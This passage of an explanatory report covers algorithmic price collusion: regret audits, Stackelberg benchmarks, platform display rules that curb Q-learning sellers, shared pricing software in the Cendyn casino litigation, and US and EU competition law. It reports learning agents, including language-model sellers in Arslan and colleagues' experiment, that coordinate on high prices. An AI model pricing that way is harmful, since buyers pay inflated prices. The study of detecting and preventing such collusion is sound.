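A regret audit can also fail an innocent price leader. In the duopoly, the leader charges 4.29 and the follower best-responds with 4.07. With the follower's price fixed at 4.07, the leader's best price is 4.02, and charging 4.29 instead costs it 0.14 per period, or about 0.4% of its profit. Hartline and colleagues (2024) treat such outcomes as collusion if they arise because sellers anticipate their rivals' reactions instead of best-responding in each round. Hartline's later work, discussed at the beginning, leaves open whether a committed leader is colluding.

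A test that tolerated a little regret would clear this leader, but it would not work in every market. In Brown and MacKay's example, the slow firm charges 1.50 and the fast firm 1.25, and the slow firm's regret is 0.14, or 12.5% of its profit. If the two firms colluded fully and both charged 1.50, each would have a regret of only 0.06, so any threshold high enough to clear the innocent slow firm would also clear the colluding firms.

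The result also depends on how long a round is. If the follower changes its price within the round, the leader's sales already reflect the follower's response, and a price of 4.29 leaves no regret. But if two colluding sellers matched each other's price cuts within the round, each would face demand of 12 − p, and the monopoly price of 6 would also leave no regret.

A fairer benchmark is the Stackelberg outcome, calculated from the follower's one-period best response rather than its actual behaviour. Otherwise, the benchmark would treat a follower's retaliation as an ordinary market condition. We can judge the follower by comparing its price with its one-period best response. If the leader charges 6, the follower's best response is 4.50, which earns 40.5. A follower that charges 6 instead earns 36, and we would need to explain why it gave up 4.5 in profit.

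The choice of benchmark also affects how to interpret the collusion index. In the standard demand model, price leadership alone gives an average index of 0.38. An observed index of 0.50 is therefore halfway from the Nash outcome to monopoly, but about a fifth of the way from the Stackelberg outcome to monopoly.

The table applies the tests to three versions of the duopoly. The colluding sellers punish a cut by charging 4 for two periods, as in the earlier example. The coupled learners have both settled at 6 and cannot see each other's prices.

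| Test | Innocent leader and follower | Colluding pair | Coupled learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 4.29 and 4.07 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Rival's total response to a forced cut of 1.5 | 0.375 when the leader cuts | 4 | 0 |
| Response left after subtracting best responses | 0 | 2.625 | 0 |
| Frozen sellers get new partners | No change if the new follower best-responds | Prices stay high only if the new partner's strategy is compatible | Prices stay at 6 |
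| Regret per period, with the rival's price held fixed | Leader 0.14, follower 0 | 4.5 each | 4.5 each |
| Collusion index measured from Nash | 0.16 | 1 | 1 |
| Collusion index measured from Stackelberg | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No single test separates all three cases, but two tests together can. The follower's regret separates the innocent market from the other two, and the corrected response to a forced price cut separates punishment from coupling. Re-matching frozen sellers helps little here, because prices could stay the same in all three markets.

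Using the Stackelberg benchmark requires independent evidence that one seller leads, such as records that it changes its price weekly while its rival reprices hourly. Otherwise, any seller could defend a high price by calling itself the leader. If both sellers made that claim, neither would be best-responding as a follower, and the benchmark would not apply.

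## Can platforms and laws keep learning sellers from coordinating?

A marketplace can use its display rules to make high prices unprofitable for sellers, but it may also earn more when prices are high. Software suppliers that recommend prices to several competitors can even lead them towards coordination. Competition law covers some of this conduct, but in the United States it depends on an agreement, and learning sellers can coordinate without one.

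### Hiding expensive sellers

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) trained a platform to set a price threshold and hide any seller that charged more. Two Q-learning sellers competed in the standard demand model, with a unit cost of 1 and five possible prices from 0.95 to 2.10. They trained the platform with the Stackelberg POMDP method described earlier, using consumer surplus, the customers' total net benefit, as its reward.

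Brero and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold leaves only one equilibrium, in which prices are close to cost. Suppose cost is 1 and the threshold is 1.10. A seller that charges more than 1.10 sells nothing, and one that charges 1 makes no profit. Between 1 and 1.10, each seller gains by raising its price, because without a threshold its best price would be above 1.25 whatever its rival charged. Both therefore charge 1.10. They also have no reason to collude, since they would lose all their customers if they raised prices together. The threshold works the same way whether punishment, coupling or a price leader would otherwise have raised prices.

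The experiment compared learned thresholds with two rules by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest. The first shows only the cheaper seller. The second also shows a single seller but takes past prices into account. Both rules increased consumer surplus, the second by more. The learned thresholds did better still, with surplus close to its maximum of about 0.94. Under them, both sellers stayed visible and charged 1.24, the lowest profitable price available. A single visible seller at that price would give a surplus of only 0.77 by the model's demand formula, because customers also value choice. A platform that learned alongside the sellers and collected rewards throughout did no better than the second rule.

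The Nash price in this market is 1.47, so the learned threshold caps prices below the competitive level, which goes further than undoing collusion. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers measured the hand-made rules after the sellers had converged, but the learned rules after only 50,000 rounds, when the sellers still chose about 60% of their prices at random. They switched off this randomness before measuring surplus. More learning would probably change little under a tight threshold, because sellers cannot profit from higher prices.

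Cost changes are a bigger problem. If the threshold is 1.24 and the unit cost rises to 1.38, no seller can make a profit. In tests with costs of 1.38 and 1.67, a fixed threshold left customers with no surplus. A threshold that varied with the posted prices worked much better, provided that the researchers had replaced the sellers' prices with random ones 40% of the time when scoring the platform in training. The platform then showed sellers whose higher costs forced them to charge more, and still limited collusion when the cost was 1.

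### Rules for unknown costs

Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended this experiment to sellers whose unit cost is either 1 or 1.5, without telling the platform which. The table shows consumer surplus under several display rules.

| Display rule | Cost of 1 | Cost of 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 1.55 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Hand-made rule with two limits | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
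| Learned rules, mean of 25 runs | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Learned rules, median of 25 runs | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.743 |
| Best rule from a random search | 0.514 | 0.413 | 0.464 |

A fixed threshold has to be high enough for the high-cost sellers. The surplus figures imply that low-cost sellers also charged 1.55, which is above their Nash price, so the cap gave them a price to aim for.

The hand-made rule avoids this by rewarding the cheaper seller. It shows both sellers if neither charges more than 1.31. If either charges more, it shows only the cheaper one, or both if their prices are equal. It hides any seller that charges more than 1.55. Low-cost sellers usually settled at 1.31 and high-cost sellers at 1.55, so the platform did not need to know their costs.

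On average, the learned rules beat the fixed threshold by 8.4% but did worse than the hand-made rule. Five of the 25 runs ended with rules worse than the fixed threshold. The best learned rules did slightly better than the hand-made one. Under one of these best rules, low-cost sellers reached a price of 1.31 in all 25 tests, compared with 20 of 25 under the hand-made rule. A seller that cut its price from 1.31 to 1.24 would see its profit fall from 0.152 to 0.133, and the platform would hide a seller that raised its price.

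This learned rule differs from the hand-made rule only when prices are unequal, which mostly happens while sellers are still experimenting. Its advantage therefore comes from fitting the way Q-learners experiment, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether that advantage would hold with other algorithms. A platform that does not know what software its sellers use might prefer the simpler hand-made rule.

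### Changing who competes with whom

Permanent partners raised prices in Arslan and colleagues' experiment, so a platform that assigns sellers to markets might also lower prices by changing which sellers compete with each other. It could do this without any information about costs. This is not possible where geography decides who competes, as with two petrol stations on the same road.

The evidence for sellers run by language models is mixed. Arslan and colleagues also tested models that received their own history in a prompt but no further training. Two Qwen2.5 models charged more with a permanent partner than with a new one every round, but they did so consistently only when the prompt left out the rival's price. Mistral and OLMo models charged high prices whether or not their partners changed.

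### What the platform earns from high prices

These experiments assume that the platform wants to maximise consumer surplus. If it cares only about fees, the type of fee matters. The table uses the standard demand model, with a unit cost of 1 and both sellers charging the same price. Quantities are per potential customer, and the calculation ignores how the fee affects the sellers' costs.

| Price | Units sold | Sales revenue | Consumer surplus |
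|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 (learned threshold) | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| 1.47 (Nash) | 0.94 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| 1.73 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 0.48 |
| 1.93 (joint monopoly) | 0.73 | 1.40 | 0.33 |

A platform that charges a fixed fee per sale earns most at low prices. One that takes a percentage of revenue would prefer a price of 1.73, well above the Nash price but below what colluding sellers would choose. Compared with the Nash outcome, this platform would earn 13% less commission under the learned threshold and about 6.5% more at a price of 1.73.

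In *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, Xu, Lee and Tan (2023) simulated platforms with different objectives and based the shoppers' behaviour on real data. Three Q-learning sellers set prices for 3 million periods, and the platform chose two of their products to show each shopper.

| Platform's objective | Average price | Sellers' revenue | Consumer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise revenue | 2.38 | 0.258 | 0.375 |
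| None (random display) | 1.66 | 0.216 | 0.477 |
| Maximise consumer utility | 0.91 | 0.117 | 0.651 |

Under the revenue-maximising rule, a seller that moved away from the high price became less profitable to show, so the platform showed it to fewer shoppers. This punished price cuts without the sellers having to learn to punish them. The results were similar when sellers ignored the future, which fits this explanation. Prices were also steadier under this rule than under the consumer-favouring one, so a stable price signal could be a by-product of the platform's support for high prices.

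Showing more products sometimes hurt consumers. When the utility-maximising platform showed all three products instead of two, the average price rose to 1.31 and consumer utility fell to 0.613. The platform had less influence over prices because it could no longer hide an expensive seller.

A platform that protects consumers in order to keep them as customers may still gain from higher prices. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026) models sellers that compete through advertising and prices on a platform that takes a fixed percentage of sales. Starting from almost any outcome, the platform can adjust its recommendation weights so that every seller charges more, the platform earns more and consumer surplus stays the same. The platform therefore gains from the adjustment however much it values consumer surplus.

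Platforms can also influence prices through the tools they offer sellers. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) tests whether sellers choose more collusive rules when they are given warnings about "price wars", advice from a language model, or default settings that match rivals' prices.

Collusion can benefit consumers at the platform's expense. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies Q-learning sellers that set both prices and advertising bids. When enough consumers find searching costly, the sellers learn to bid less for advertising. This lowers the cost of each sale, and prices can fall below the competitive level. A platform that broke up this collusion to protect its advertising income could therefore make shoppers pay more.

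### Shared software as a leader

A software supplier that advises several competitors can coordinate them directly. Suppose both sellers in the earlier duopoly example buy the same program. If it finds the best price for each seller given the other's price, both charge 4 and each earns 32. If it maximises their combined profit, it recommends a price of 6 to both and each earns 36.

The second program works only if both sellers follow it, because either could gain by undercutting the other, leaving its rival with only 27. Each seller therefore wants some assurance that the other will comply, and the supplier has a reason to discourage overrides.

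Guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels allege that a supplier, Cendyn, ran an arrangement of this kind. According to their complaint, as described in the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the hotels continuously sent private prices and occupancy figures to Cendyn's Rainmaker software. The software combined these data to recommend room rates, which the hotels accepted 90% of the time. Staff needed special permission to override a recommended rate, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often its staff did so.

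The guests also allege that occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while room revenue rose by 22%. This would be odd for competing casinos, which earn most of their money from gambling and so lose more from an empty room than an ordinary hotel would.

### How US courts treat shared software

The guests sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A trial court dismissed the case because it saw no agreement among the hotels themselves. On July 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed that decision.

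The Third Circuit still required an agreement, but held that a court can infer one from parallel conduct combined with other evidence, known as "plus factors". Here these included the hotels' financial difficulties, their failure to cut prices when cuts seemed to be in their interest, and the alleged exchange of private data. The judges were not persuaded that the hotels' right to override recommendations ruled out an agreement, especially since the hotels allegedly accepted 90% of them. They also did not expect the guests to explain how the software worked before getting access to evidence about it.

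The judges decided only whether the guests' allegations were enough for the case to continue. No court has found that Rainmaker fixed prices. The judges distinguished this case from one in which competitors independently use the same spreadsheet formula or forecasting program. Better forecasts can even encourage competition. The opinion cites work by Miklós-Thal and Tucker, who found that such forecasts make undercutting more tempting when customers are likely to pay high prices.

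In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, about the use of the same software in Las Vegas. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the case. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two rulings. However, the cases differ in important ways. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* explains that the Las Vegas plaintiffs had abandoned their claim of an agreement among the hotels by the time of the appeal. They also did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to advise another.

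The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus among courts that claims of an agreement can proceed if competitors allegedly pooled private data, but not otherwise. This would leave a gap, because a program that used only public prices could also recommend a price of 6 to both sellers in the duopoly. Without pooled data, the sellers' customers would probably need other evidence of an agreement, such as messages in which each seller promised to follow the program.

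Legislators and the Justice Department have also acted against shared pricing software. According to Paul, Weiss, California has restricted common pricing algorithms through AB 325, and New York has restricted the use of algorithms to set residential rents. The Justice Department settled its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, but a settlement does not decide whether the software broke the law. Restricting common algorithms does little to prevent coordination between competitors that each run their own learning program.

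### Collective dominance in the EU

European law has a concept that covers coordination without an agreement. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position, and several companies can hold such a position together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) state that collective dominance can arise from tacit coordination alone. Four factors matter:

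- The companies can arrive at a shared understanding of how to coordinate.
- Each can see whether the others are keeping to it.
- A credible deterrent makes it unattractive to depart from it.
- Customers and outside competitors cannot undermine it.

This is close to the strict definition of tacit collusion, although regulators need not prove that anyone made a threat or retaliated, because the prospect of a return to normal competition can be enough of a deterrent. The guidelines also recognise that dissimilar companies may coordinate by following a market leader. They add that algorithms from platforms or other suppliers can help such companies coordinate, and that artificial intelligence can help companies monitor each other. The European Commission expects that the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance.

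Such a finding would not be enough to make high prices illegal, because Article 102 prohibits only the abuse of dominance. The guidelines explain only abuses that exclude competitors. Sellers that coordinate and overcharge their customers without excluding competitors would raise the question of excessive pricing, a different form of abuse. The Commission acknowledges that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination, and its guidelines do not bind the courts.

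### Which mechanisms do these rules reach?

The table applies the two legal tests to the main ways prices rise. The entry on pooled data reflects a court ruling, and the others are inferences from the tests.

| How prices rise | Agreement under US Section 1? | Collective dominance in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors pool private data in shared software and follow its prices | A court may infer one | Possible |
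| Shared software recommends high prices using only public data | Unlikely without other evidence | Possible |
| Independent programs learn to punish price cuts | No | Possible |
| A follower best-responds to a price leader or a slower rival | No | Unlikely, because the follower is already undercutting |
| Learners lock in a high price or become coupled without seeing each other's prices | No | Unlikely, because they cannot monitor each other |
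| A seller commits to random prices against a no-regret learner | No | Unlikely, because it does not react to the learner's prices |
| A platform shows sellers to fewer customers after a price cut | Not if the platform acts alone | Possible, if the display rule deters price cuts |

The mechanisms that mostly fall outside both legal tests can still be costly for buyers. A regret audit could detect coupling, but neither test makes high regret unlawful. To act against the resulting prices, authorities would need a rule about the prices themselves or about how sellers train their software.
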